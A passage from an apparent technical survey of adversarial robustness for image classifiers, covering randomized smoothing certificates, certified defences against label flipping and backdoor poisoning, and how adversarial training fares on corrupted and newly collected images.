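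The theorem also shows that suitable replacements exist, but not how to find them. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) observe in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that this left some hope that finding them would take too much computation. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) weakens this hope with attacks that run in polynomial time, meaning that the computation required grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem.

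Real training data can also break the assumptions, because photographs collected from the same websites or the same few photographers are not independent draws. The bound depends on *p* as well, which may be extremely small for the outcomes that matter most. Training on CIFAR-10 gives nearly the same overall accuracy every time, so the chance that an unpoisoned training set produces a useless network could be tiny. If that chance falls exponentially with the size of the training set, the bound grows in proportion to *m* and may allow the attacker to replace every example, which would make the result trivial. The theorem is therefore more worrying for single images that a network already sometimes gets wrong.

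The same proof covers both attacks, but it gives no reason to expect that a defence against one will work against the other. In the evasion theorem the attacker slightly changes the pixels of a test image, while in the poisoning theorem the attacker replaces a few hundred training images with others that may look completely different. So a network that ignores small pixel changes can still learn the wrong thing from a correctly labelled photograph.

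## Randomized smoothing: adding noise as a provable defence

Randomized smoothing turns tolerance to random noise into a provable defence. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If the winning label leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input shorter than a certain L2 length can alter the result. The half-space formula, by contrast, only estimates the distance to a network's nearest error. The smoothing guarantee covers only the vote, and the underlying network remains as easy to attack as before.

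Most later work builds on the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Others had already proposed the method but could prove only smaller safe distances.

### From a vote to a guarantee

Let *f* be an ordinary network, known here as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier *g* gives an image *x* whichever label *f* gives most often to noisy copies of it:

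$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here η is the same Gaussian noise as before, with standard deviation σ. Let *p<sub>A</sub>* be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and *p<sub>B</sub>* the share that get the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance *R* of *x*, where

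$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Suppose σ is 0.5, and *f* labels 90% of the noisy copies of our ship photograph "ship" and 10% "airplane". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If the runner-up label got only 5% of the copies and other labels got the remaining 5%, *R* would rise to about 0.73.

With two classes, *p<sub>B</sub>* is 1 − *p<sub>A</sub>* and the formula simplifies to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p<sub>A</sub>*). This is the half-space distance of the previous section, with 1 − *p<sub>A</sub>* as the error rate μ. Here it is a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary of *g*, whatever the shape of the boundary of *f*. The base network may well mislabel some image only 0.1 away from the ship, but the smoothed classifier still labels that image "ship" because the base network labels most of its noisy copies correctly.

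### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

When an attacker changes the photograph by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. We know only that *f* labels 90% of the old cloud "ship". To find the worst possible vote in the new cloud, we can look for the *f* that fits this fact and makes the most errors there.

That *f* has its errors where the move increases the probability most. At any point *z*, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is

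$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The ratio grows as *z* moves in the direction of δ and stays the same as *z* moves at right angles to δ. So the worst *f* mislabels the 10% of the old cloud that lies farthest along δ, and its errors fill a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. (This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on how to tell two distributions apart.) For this *f*, the share of "ship" votes after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p<sub>A</sub>*) − ‖δ‖<sub>2</sub>/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, a tie. Any other *f* that fits the 90% keeps at least this share of "ship" votes, so "ship" wins after any change shorter than 0.64.

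Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because *f* might be that worst case. If *f* is a two-class linear classifier, smoothing doesn't change its labels, and *R* is the exact distance to its boundary.

The proof depends only on how often *f* gives each answer, so it also applies when *f* isn't a network or even a classifier. For example, *f* could be the rule a detector uses to accept or reject unfamiliar inputs, or an entire training procedure.

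### Sampling, counting and abstaining

Exact vote shares are out of reach for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Train *f* on images with Gaussian noise at the same σ.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the test image, and take the most common label as the likely winner.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
4. From the count, calculate a lower bound on *p<sub>A</sub>* that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use 1 minus this bound for *p<sub>B</sub>*.
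5. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The theorem holds however *f* was trained, but without the first step the vote would usually be too split to certify anything. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical length of 27.7, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64 in the example, and an ordinary network has not been trained on pictures that noisy. The third step uses fresh copies because picking the winner and counting its votes on the same copies would bias the count upwards.

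If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "ship", the lower bound is about 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63, only slightly less than if the true share were known to be 90%. Sampling reduces the radius more when the vote is nearly unanimous. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, as many as 7 in 100,000 of all possible noisy copies could get a different label, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

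The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance per image of certifying too large a radius. It also certifies only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius *r*, which is the share of test images that get the right label with a certified radius of at least *r*. Unlike accuracy under a particular attack, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy that no future attack can reduce, apart from the small sampling risk.

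Prediction without a certificate takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies of each ImageNet image, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also exploit abstention. A change slightly shorter than *R* can bring the vote close to a tie, so the classifier often abstains, although it almost never gives a different label.

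### Certified accuracy on ImageNet since 2019

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, or of 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels.

Later researchers mostly kept the theorem and improved the base classifier. Salman and colleagues trained it adversarially, using attacks aimed at the smoothed classifier. This raised certified accuracy to 56% at radius 0.5 and 20% at radius 3.0, so a defence against evasion attacks also improved the votes on noisy images.

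A bigger gain came from removing the noise before classification. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise from pictures. Such a model handles many noise levels, numbered by a timestep *t*. At each level it expects the picture scaled by √α<sub>*t*</sub> plus noise of variance 1 − α<sub>*t*</sub>. To remove noise of size σ, they choose the *t* for which

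$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

They then scale the noisy picture by √α<sub>*t*</sub>, run the denoiser once and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. Neither model needs retraining.

A diffusion model generates a picture by running hundreds of small denoising steps. For smoothing, a single step gives higher accuracy than many, probably because each further step adds a little new noise, which destroys information about the original. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise attributes extra variance on ImageNet to the additional steps.

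Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% at radius 0.5, about 14 points above the best earlier method, but only 13.1% at radius 3.0, where an earlier result was 23.4%. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a second round of smoothing after the denoiser and raised the best result at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%.

Denoised pictures still differ from clean photographs, especially at large σ. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, used a procedure like PGD to find noise whose removal leaves a picture that the classifier gets wrong, and then trained the classifier on those pictures. Their results are the best in this comparison:

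| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Images tested | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The figures in the last row come from only 100 test images, so each could be off by almost 10 points. The rows also differ in more than the defence. Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, while the classifier in the second row is a much larger network with extra training data and 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, so part of the progress in certified accuracy comes from better image classification.

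### Choosing the noise level

A larger σ allows certification at larger radii but obscures more of the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report results for one denoised classifier on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25, it labels 86.6% of the images correctly and certifies 57.0% at radius 0.5, but none at radius 1.0. With σ = 1.0, it certifies 19.3% at radius 1.0, but labels only 48.0% correctly even with no attack.

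Sun and colleagues therefore use a second network to set σ for each image. The theorem assumes a fixed σ, but an attacker might change the image so that the second network outputs a different one. They proved that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified radius, and they ensure this by smoothing the second network too. The final radius is the smaller of the classifier's certified radius and the radius within which σ is guaranteed to stay constant.

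On ImageNet, their method certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. A single σ of 0.5, without fine-tuning, certified 64.4% and 0% at the same radii. Choosing σ per image extends the guarantee to larger radii but slightly lowers accuracy at small ones.

### Computation and the L2 norm

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, a figure *RRISE* (2026) also gives. Large denoisers add even more computation to each vote. *LipNeXt* (2026) instead certifies networks designed to limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, and extends this approach to models with billions of parameters.

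A more basic limitation is that the certificates are for the L2 norm. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that an L2 certificate implies one for the L∞ norm, but with a radius smaller by a factor of √*d*, where *d* is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75. The best adversarially trained networks still classify about 75% correctly under AutoAttack, though only the 8.8% is a proven minimum. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only against L∞ changes of up to about a third of 1/255.

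A different kind of noise doesn't solve the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that if noise protects every base classifier up to an L∞ radius ε, its typical size in nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to ε√*d*. In large enough images, the noise hides the picture. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable L∞ radius shrinks as 1/√*d*, a rate that Gaussian noise already achieves.

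According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), the barrier applies only to methods that use no information about the base classifier beyond its probability of answering correctly under noise. A method that measured more about the classifier might certify more, but one such attempt was 100 times slower.

### Random labels against label flipping

Smoothing can also defend against poisoned training data if we treat training and prediction as a single function that takes a training set and a test image and outputs a label. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to an attacker who changes only the training labels, not the images.

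They randomise the training labels, flipping each one independently with probability *q*. The prediction for a test image is the majority vote over classifiers trained on all the possible noisy versions of the labels. What they certify is a number of labels, *r*, that an attacker could change anywhere in the training set without altering the prediction for that image. With two classes, and a share *p* of the vote for the winner, the prediction is safe if

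$$r \le \frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\big(\frac{q}{1-q}\big)}$$

Training thousands of networks on different labels would take a lot of computation, and sampling would also be too imprecise. With *q* = 0.0001, a value that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, even 100,000 classifiers in perfect agreement could not certify a single flip by the formula. Certifying 23 flips requires the losing label's share of the vote to be below 10<sup>−184</sup>, which no experiment could establish by counting votes.

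Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a simple classifier, a linear model fitted by least squares to features from a fixed network. The model's output for a test image is then a weighted sum of the training labels, and a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance that random label flips push this sum across the threshold. Because nothing is sampled, the certificate holds with certainty.

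They tested the method on Dogfish, which has 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet. For over 99% of test images, an attacker could change an undefended classifier's answer by flipping at most 23 labels, chosen separately for each image. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips (1.3% of the training set) on 81.3% of test images. On CIFAR-10, the method's certified accuracy was at least 50% for up to 175 flips (0.35% of the labels) and better than chance for up to 427.

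The method assumes the features are clean. For Dogfish, they came from a network trained on ImageNet without any dogs or fish, and for CIFAR-10, they came from a method that uses no labels. The certificate would not cover a network that learned its features from the poisoned labels.

### Random training images against backdoors

In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) randomise the training images instead. They add Gaussian noise to every image in the training set, train a model on the result, and repeat with fresh noise until they have 1,000 models, or 200 for larger photographs. The models then vote on each test image.

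Let δ<sub>*i*</sub> be the pattern that the attacker added to training image *i*. The certificate uses the same radius as before, but the length it limits is that of all the patterns together:

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2^2} < \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

If this holds, the vote on a test image is the same as if the patterns had never been in the training images, whether or not the test image contains the trigger. For one pattern repeated in *r* images, the pattern's permitted length is proportional to 1/√*r*.

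The method can certify only small amounts of poisoning. On CIFAR-10, Weber and colleagues used σ = 0.2 and triggers with an L2 length of 0.1, equivalent to changing one colour value by about 26 on a scale of 0 to 255. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the certified radius is about 0.49, which covers such a trigger in at most 24 training images. A bright yellow square of 3 × 3 pixels that changes each of its 27 colour values by half the range has a length of 2.6, so the method could not certify it even in a single image.

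The experiments were also small. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 50 images. They measured accuracy on triggered test images that had fooled an ordinarily trained model. Certified accuracy was about 24% on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and between 9% and 16% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The models labelled about 43% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the certificate understates the protection against these triggers. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell by about 3 points, to 57%.

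Models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so each model also needs noise added to the test image. Weber and colleagues derive this noise from a hash of the model's file, which makes the noise a fixed part of that model, so the proof still holds. Without noise on the test image, certified accuracy on ImageNette at small radii drops from around 80% to around 20%.

The certificate also covers only the patterns. It compares the poisoned training set with one that lacks the patterns but keeps any false labels, so an attacker can still do damage by flipping labels.

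### One proof, separate guarantees

The three methods share a proof, but each guarantee covers only the data that the defender randomises. Smoothing a model over its test inputs gives no guarantee against poisoning, because the theorem for test images applies to any trained network *f*, including a poisoned one. Suppose poisoned data has trained *f* to label anything with a yellow square "truck", and the square remains visible through the noise. Then *f* will label nearly all noisy copies of a ship with the square "truck", and the procedure will certify that label with a large radius. The certificate is valid, since small further changes to the picture will not alter the label, but it gives no protection against the backdoor.

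Conversely, the certificate of Weber and colleagues does not protect against evasion attacks on the finished models, because it compares two training sets on the same test image.

A defender who wants both guarantees has to protect both training and testing, and prove a guarantee that covers the two together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does this with methods from differential privacy, which studies how much a random procedure's output can depend on any one piece of data. It analyses the training step and the noisy test step separately, then combines the results into one certificate against an attacker who changes both the training data and the test inputs. The experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

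*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) allows more kinds of randomness at once. It trains models on random samples of the training set, with noise on the images and labels, and adds noise to the test image. Random sampling helps because, when only a few examples are poisoned, many samples contain none of them, and the models trained on those samples cast unaffected votes. Weber and colleagues' method is the special case with noise on the images and no sampling.

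Earlier proofs needed a new derivation for each combination of noise and attack. Rose and Oprea instead bound how much an attack can shift the distribution of the noisy data, one component at a time, then combine the bounds using general rules. The resulting certificate sets separate limits on the number of poisoned examples and the changes to each training image, each label and the test image.

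## Adversarial training tested on corrupted images

Adversarial training might also help a network handle noise, blur and fog that no attacker chose, because it trains the network to withstand the worst small change to each image. The noise-distance formula gives a reason to expect this for Gaussian noise, but not for fog. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training has made networks better at handling noise and some kinds of blur, but worse at handling fog and low contrast. On ImageNet, standard adversarial training has done more harm than good.

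### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

The standard corruption tests are ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. Both use the same 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** low contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

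CIFAR-10-C therefore has 75 corrupted versions of each of its 10,000 photographs. Researchers should keep these corruptions out of training, because the aim is to measure how well a network handles types of damage it was not trained on. Training on Gaussian noise partly breaks this rule, since three of the 15 corruptions are forms of noise.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. The published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, and Ford and colleagues found that the compression itself changes the results. With the most severe Gaussian noise, their noise-trained network labelled 57% of images correctly when they added the noise directly but only 10% when they used the published files, although the two versions look almost the same to people. Papers also count different corruptions. Ford and colleagues, for example, used speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of Gaussian noise and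 frost.

### A gain on CIFAR-10 and a loss on ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. Its accuracy on the corrupted images averaged 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary network. But it did worse than the ordinary network at the most severe levels of contrast loss (55.3% against 85.7%) and fog (44.2% against 76.6%). A network trained on mild Gaussian noise had a similar average, 81.2%, but its accuracy at the most severe level of contrast loss was even lower, at 19.4%.

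They could not repeat the test on ImageNet because nobody had yet released a robust network for it. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues tested two that other groups had since trained against L∞ attacks. Each scored about 10 points lower on ImageNet-C than an ordinary network of the same type. The ResNet-50 scored 29.1%, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary version, and the larger ResNet-152 scored 35.0%, compared with 45.0%.

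The table compares the CIFAR-10 results from Ford and colleagues with the ResNet-152 results from Rusak and colleagues, averaged over the five severities:

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, ordinary | CIFAR-10-C, adversarial | ImageNet-C, ordinary | ImageNet-C, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 34.3% | 34.4% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 45.1% | 22.1% |
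| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 49.1% | 4.6% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| All 15 | 76.3% | 80.9% | 45.0% | 35.0% |

Adversarial training does worst on fog and low contrast on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, large gains on noise and glass blur more than offset these losses, but there are no such large gains on ImageNet.

Part of the loss on ImageNet is probably due to lower accuracy in general. In a separate test, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled 60.5% of clean images correctly, about 15 points fewer than the ordinary one's 75.2%. That gap can't explain the drop in fog, where the adversarially trained ResNet-152 labelled fewer than one image in twenty correctly.

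Even the gain on CIFAR-10 depends on the averaging method. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on the same 15 corruptions as Ford and colleagues. Average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.0%, but mean corruption error worsened from 100 to 108. This measure divides a network's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's, then averages the ratios. In fog, the error rate rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7. On glass blur, it fell from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46. The improvement on glass blur is larger in percentage points, but the loss in fog moves the average ratio about three times as much. Plain accuracy suits a user who expects all the corruptions equally often, while mean corruption error gives more weight to added errors on corruptions the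 ordinary network handled well.

### The size of the training perturbation

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, noticed that earlier researchers had tested publicly available networks without adjusting the perturbation budget used in training. The networks' developers had trained them to resist attacks, and the best budget for that may not be the best for fog or blur.

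Kireev and colleagues trained a series of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different L∞ budgets. Ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy on corrupted images. Adversarial training gave 73.8% with the usual budget of 8/255, but 82.7% with a budget of 1/255. Training with an L2 budget of 0.1, a fifth of the usual limit, gave 83.4%. The small budgets lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 95.1% to 93.3% for L∞ and 93.6% for L2. The researchers attribute this pattern to the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. As the budget grows, accuracy on clean images falls, and eventually accuracy on corrupted images falls with it.

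They chose the budgets by trying many values on the same corruptions used for the final score, which could have inflated that score. But choosing them on a separate set of corruptions led to the same results.

The budget explains only part of the disagreement. At 8/255, Ford and colleagues found a gain of almost five points, while Kireev and colleagues found a small loss. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and different training settings. A better budget also helps little on larger photographs. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, the best L∞ budget raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 47.7%, and the best L2 budget raised it to 48.4%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on images with fog or low contrast still fell, even with the small budget. Adversarial training can lower accuracy on corrupted images, but with a well-chosen budget it clearly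 raises overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and barely changes it on ImageNet.

The choice of budget is also a compromise, because resistance to attack does not extend much beyond the budget used in training. A network trained at 1/255 to handle blurry images better is unlikely to withstand attacks at 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, smaller budgets also improved calibration on corrupted images. Expected calibration error fell from 16.6% to 10.8% with the L∞ budget of 1/255. On the ImageNet subset, L∞ training raised the error from 10.0% to 12.4%, while L2 training lowered it slightly, to 9.4%.

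### Why tiny attacks can teach more than large noise

It is surprising that adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.1 helps at all, because most corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are more than ten times larger. Their average L2 size ranges from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightness change. Kireev and colleagues suggest that the explanation is similar to the one for random noise, where pushing the nearest error farther from an image also tends to reduce errors among much larger random changes.

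A network trained only on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 trains on almost no images much closer to the originals than the noise's typical length of 2.77. When Kireev and colleagues measured such a network's loss at different noise levels, it was lowest near the level used in training and higher for both stronger and *weaker* noise. Adversarial training, which searches the whole region inside its budget, did not show this pattern.

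Mixing in clean images largely solves the problem. With noise on every training image, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5%. With noise on only half of them, and with σ raised to 0.1, it was 85.0%, higher than for adversarial training. On the ImageNet subset, the same change raised accuracy from 46.7% to 55.2%. The test contains noise, which favours noise training, but Rusak and colleagues found that noise training also helps with other corruptions. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with strong noise (σ = 0.5) on half the images, its accuracy on the 12 corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

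Rusak and colleagues also tried a compromise between random noise and an attack. They trained the classifier against a second network that generates noise to cause as many errors as possible. This generator does not receive the image as input and controls only the kind of noise, such as how often large values occur and how the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated. The method raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.4%, compared with 49.4% for training with simple Gaussian noise. When the noise corruptions were excluded, the two methods were level, at 47.0% and 47.1%, so the adversary added little on other kinds of corruption.

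Noise training also gives some protection against evasion, but far less than adversarial training does. Rusak and colleagues attacked their networks with an L∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 18.1% accuracy, the noise-trained one 28.1% and the adversarially trained one 58.5%.

### Coarse patterns and fine detail

Yin and colleagues propose an explanation for the different results on noise and fog, based on the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Wide stripes, or low frequencies, capture the broad layout of light and dark, and narrow stripes, or high frequencies, capture edges and fine texture. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly, so a larger share of it is in the high frequencies than in a photograph. Blur mostly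 removes high frequencies, while fog and low contrast mostly change the low ones.

They hypothesize that adversarial training and noise training both make a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse patterns. Noise and blur would then damage information the network hardly uses, while fog would damage the coarse patterns it now depends on.

Fine detail helps an ordinary network classify images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images that kept only the high frequencies. The networks got more than 50% right, although people can see almost nothing in such pictures. Other networks got more than 30% right from the low frequencies alone, which look like blobs of colour.

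To test the hypothesis, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 photographs, each with an L2 length of 4, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained and noise-trained networks did far better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the lowest. Random noise restricted to a band of frequencies gave similar results. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others in the narrowest low-frequency band, but far more in high-frequency bands.

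Much of what adversarial training does for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, good and bad, seems to come from a shift towards coarse patterns. The most persuasive test of this used no adversarial training. Yin and colleagues trained an ordinary network with a filter in front of it that removed high frequencies. Accuracy on glass blur rose from 56.8% to 87.7%, but accuracy in fog fell from 90.0% to 81.9%. Average accuracy on corrupted images was 83.0%, two points higher than with adversarial training. On ImageNet, a filter that removed low frequencies had the opposite effect, raising accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowering it on noise and blur.

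The frequency explanation fails in one important case, because training on low-frequency noise didn't help with fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more resistant to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that the low frequencies hold too much of a photograph's content for a network to learn to ignore them, whereas it can do without much of the fine detail. A corruption's frequency still predicts fairly well whether adversarial training will help or hurt, but training on noise with the same frequencies doesn't necessarily protect a network against that corruption.

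Filtering out high frequencies is also a poor defence against evasion. The ordinary network is fragile at nearly every frequency, so an attacker can search for errors among the low ones. This helps explain why JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, failed as a defence. When Yin and colleagues ran PGD against the ordinary network, the perturbations spread evenly over all frequencies. Against the adversarially trained network, PGD already concentrated its changes in the low frequencies.

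Training on more varied images avoids much of the trade-off. AutoAugment is a set of image transformations that other researchers chose to raise accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, which overlap with corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and trained a network with the rest. The network averaged 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and reached 94.6% on images with added fog. It was more accurate than the ordinary network on every corruption except pixelation.

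Adversarial training can still improve such methods. Kireev and colleagues developed a version that perturbs the network's internal activations as well as the pixels, and combined it with AugMix, which blends several randomly transformed copies of each image. Adding it to the strongest version of AugMix raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on the ImageNet subset.

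### Training on one attack and testing on another

Fog and blur differ from an L∞ attack in two ways at once, since nobody chooses them to cause errors and they change the image differently. To separate these, one can keep the attacker and vary only the kind of change. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, did this with ResNet-50 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet. They used five kinds of attack:

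- L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, which change pixel values under different limits. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- A JPEG attack, which limits the changes to the numbers that JPEG compression stores instead of the changes to pixels.
- An elastic attack, which moves pixels around smoothly, as if the picture were on a rubber sheet.

The researchers trained networks on each kind of attack at several strengths, and tested every network against 32 combinations of attack and strength. Varying the strength matters because robustness to one kind of attack can seem to transfer well to another just because the second attack is weak, or badly just because it is strong.

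The clearest conflict involved the elastic attack. Training on strong elastic attacks generally improved accuracy against other strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all four other kinds. L2 training transferred better than L∞ training. It was slightly worse against L∞ attacks but better against all the others, which is consistent with its small advantage on corrupted images.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, extended the comparison to 21 attacks on CIFAR-10. Three are the L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. Most of the others are "semantic" attacks, in which the attacker adjusts a visible effect, such as fog, snow, blur or an overlaid wood grain, to cause errors. They took a network already trained on L∞ attacks, trained it for three more passes through the data on one attack at a time, and recorded how its accuracy against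 the others changed.

Training on L∞, L2 or L1 attacks improved accuracy against most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced accuracy against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. Summed over all pairs of attacks, the losses in accuracy exceeded the gains. Training on the pixelation attack even reduced accuracy against pixelation itself. Starting with a network already trained on L∞ attacks may explain some of this imbalance, because such a network has more resistance to those attacks to lose.

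Training on a mixture of attacks worked much better than training on one. Wang and colleagues built a method that picks one attack for each training step, based partly on how training on it has affected the others. After ten passes through the data, average accuracy rose from 31.1% to 52.9% against the L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and from 35.9% to 50.7% against the others. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 82.9% to 85.3%. An older method that picks attacks at random did about as well, with 53.8% and 49.0%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the mixture rather than from how the attacks are chosen.

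Training on some attacks still reduced robustness to others. As Wang and colleagues added semantic attacks to the mixture, accuracy against the L∞, L2 and L1 attacks slowly declined. Adding the group of edge, fog and texture attacks slightly reduced robustness to two other groups, one of which included the elastic and pixelation attacks. Robustness to a group that included snow and JPEG attacks hardly changed with any addition.

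### Newly collected photographs

Programs generate all the corruptions above. Photographs taken in a new place can differ in lighting, background, angle and type of object, and nobody can write those differences down as an operation on pixels. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. They evaluated 204 ImageNet networks, many of them trained for robustness, in 213 test conditions. The natural tests included ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure used for the original test set, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied scenes.

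A more accurate network usually does better on new photographs too, so higher accuracy there doesn't by itself show that a robustness method worked. Suppose one network scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the new one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points to the first network's five. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to the results of ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the new test from accuracy on the original. They define the effective robustness of a network *f* as its distance above that curve:

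$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

They also measure relative robustness, which is how much a method changes a network's accuracy on the new test. A useful method should raise both relative and effective robustness, since a method could raise effective robustness just by lowering accuracy on the original test more than on the new one.

On ImageNetV2, the curve predicts the accuracy of ordinary networks almost perfectly, and most networks trained for robustness also lie close to it. Across the natural tests, robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness on real photographs.

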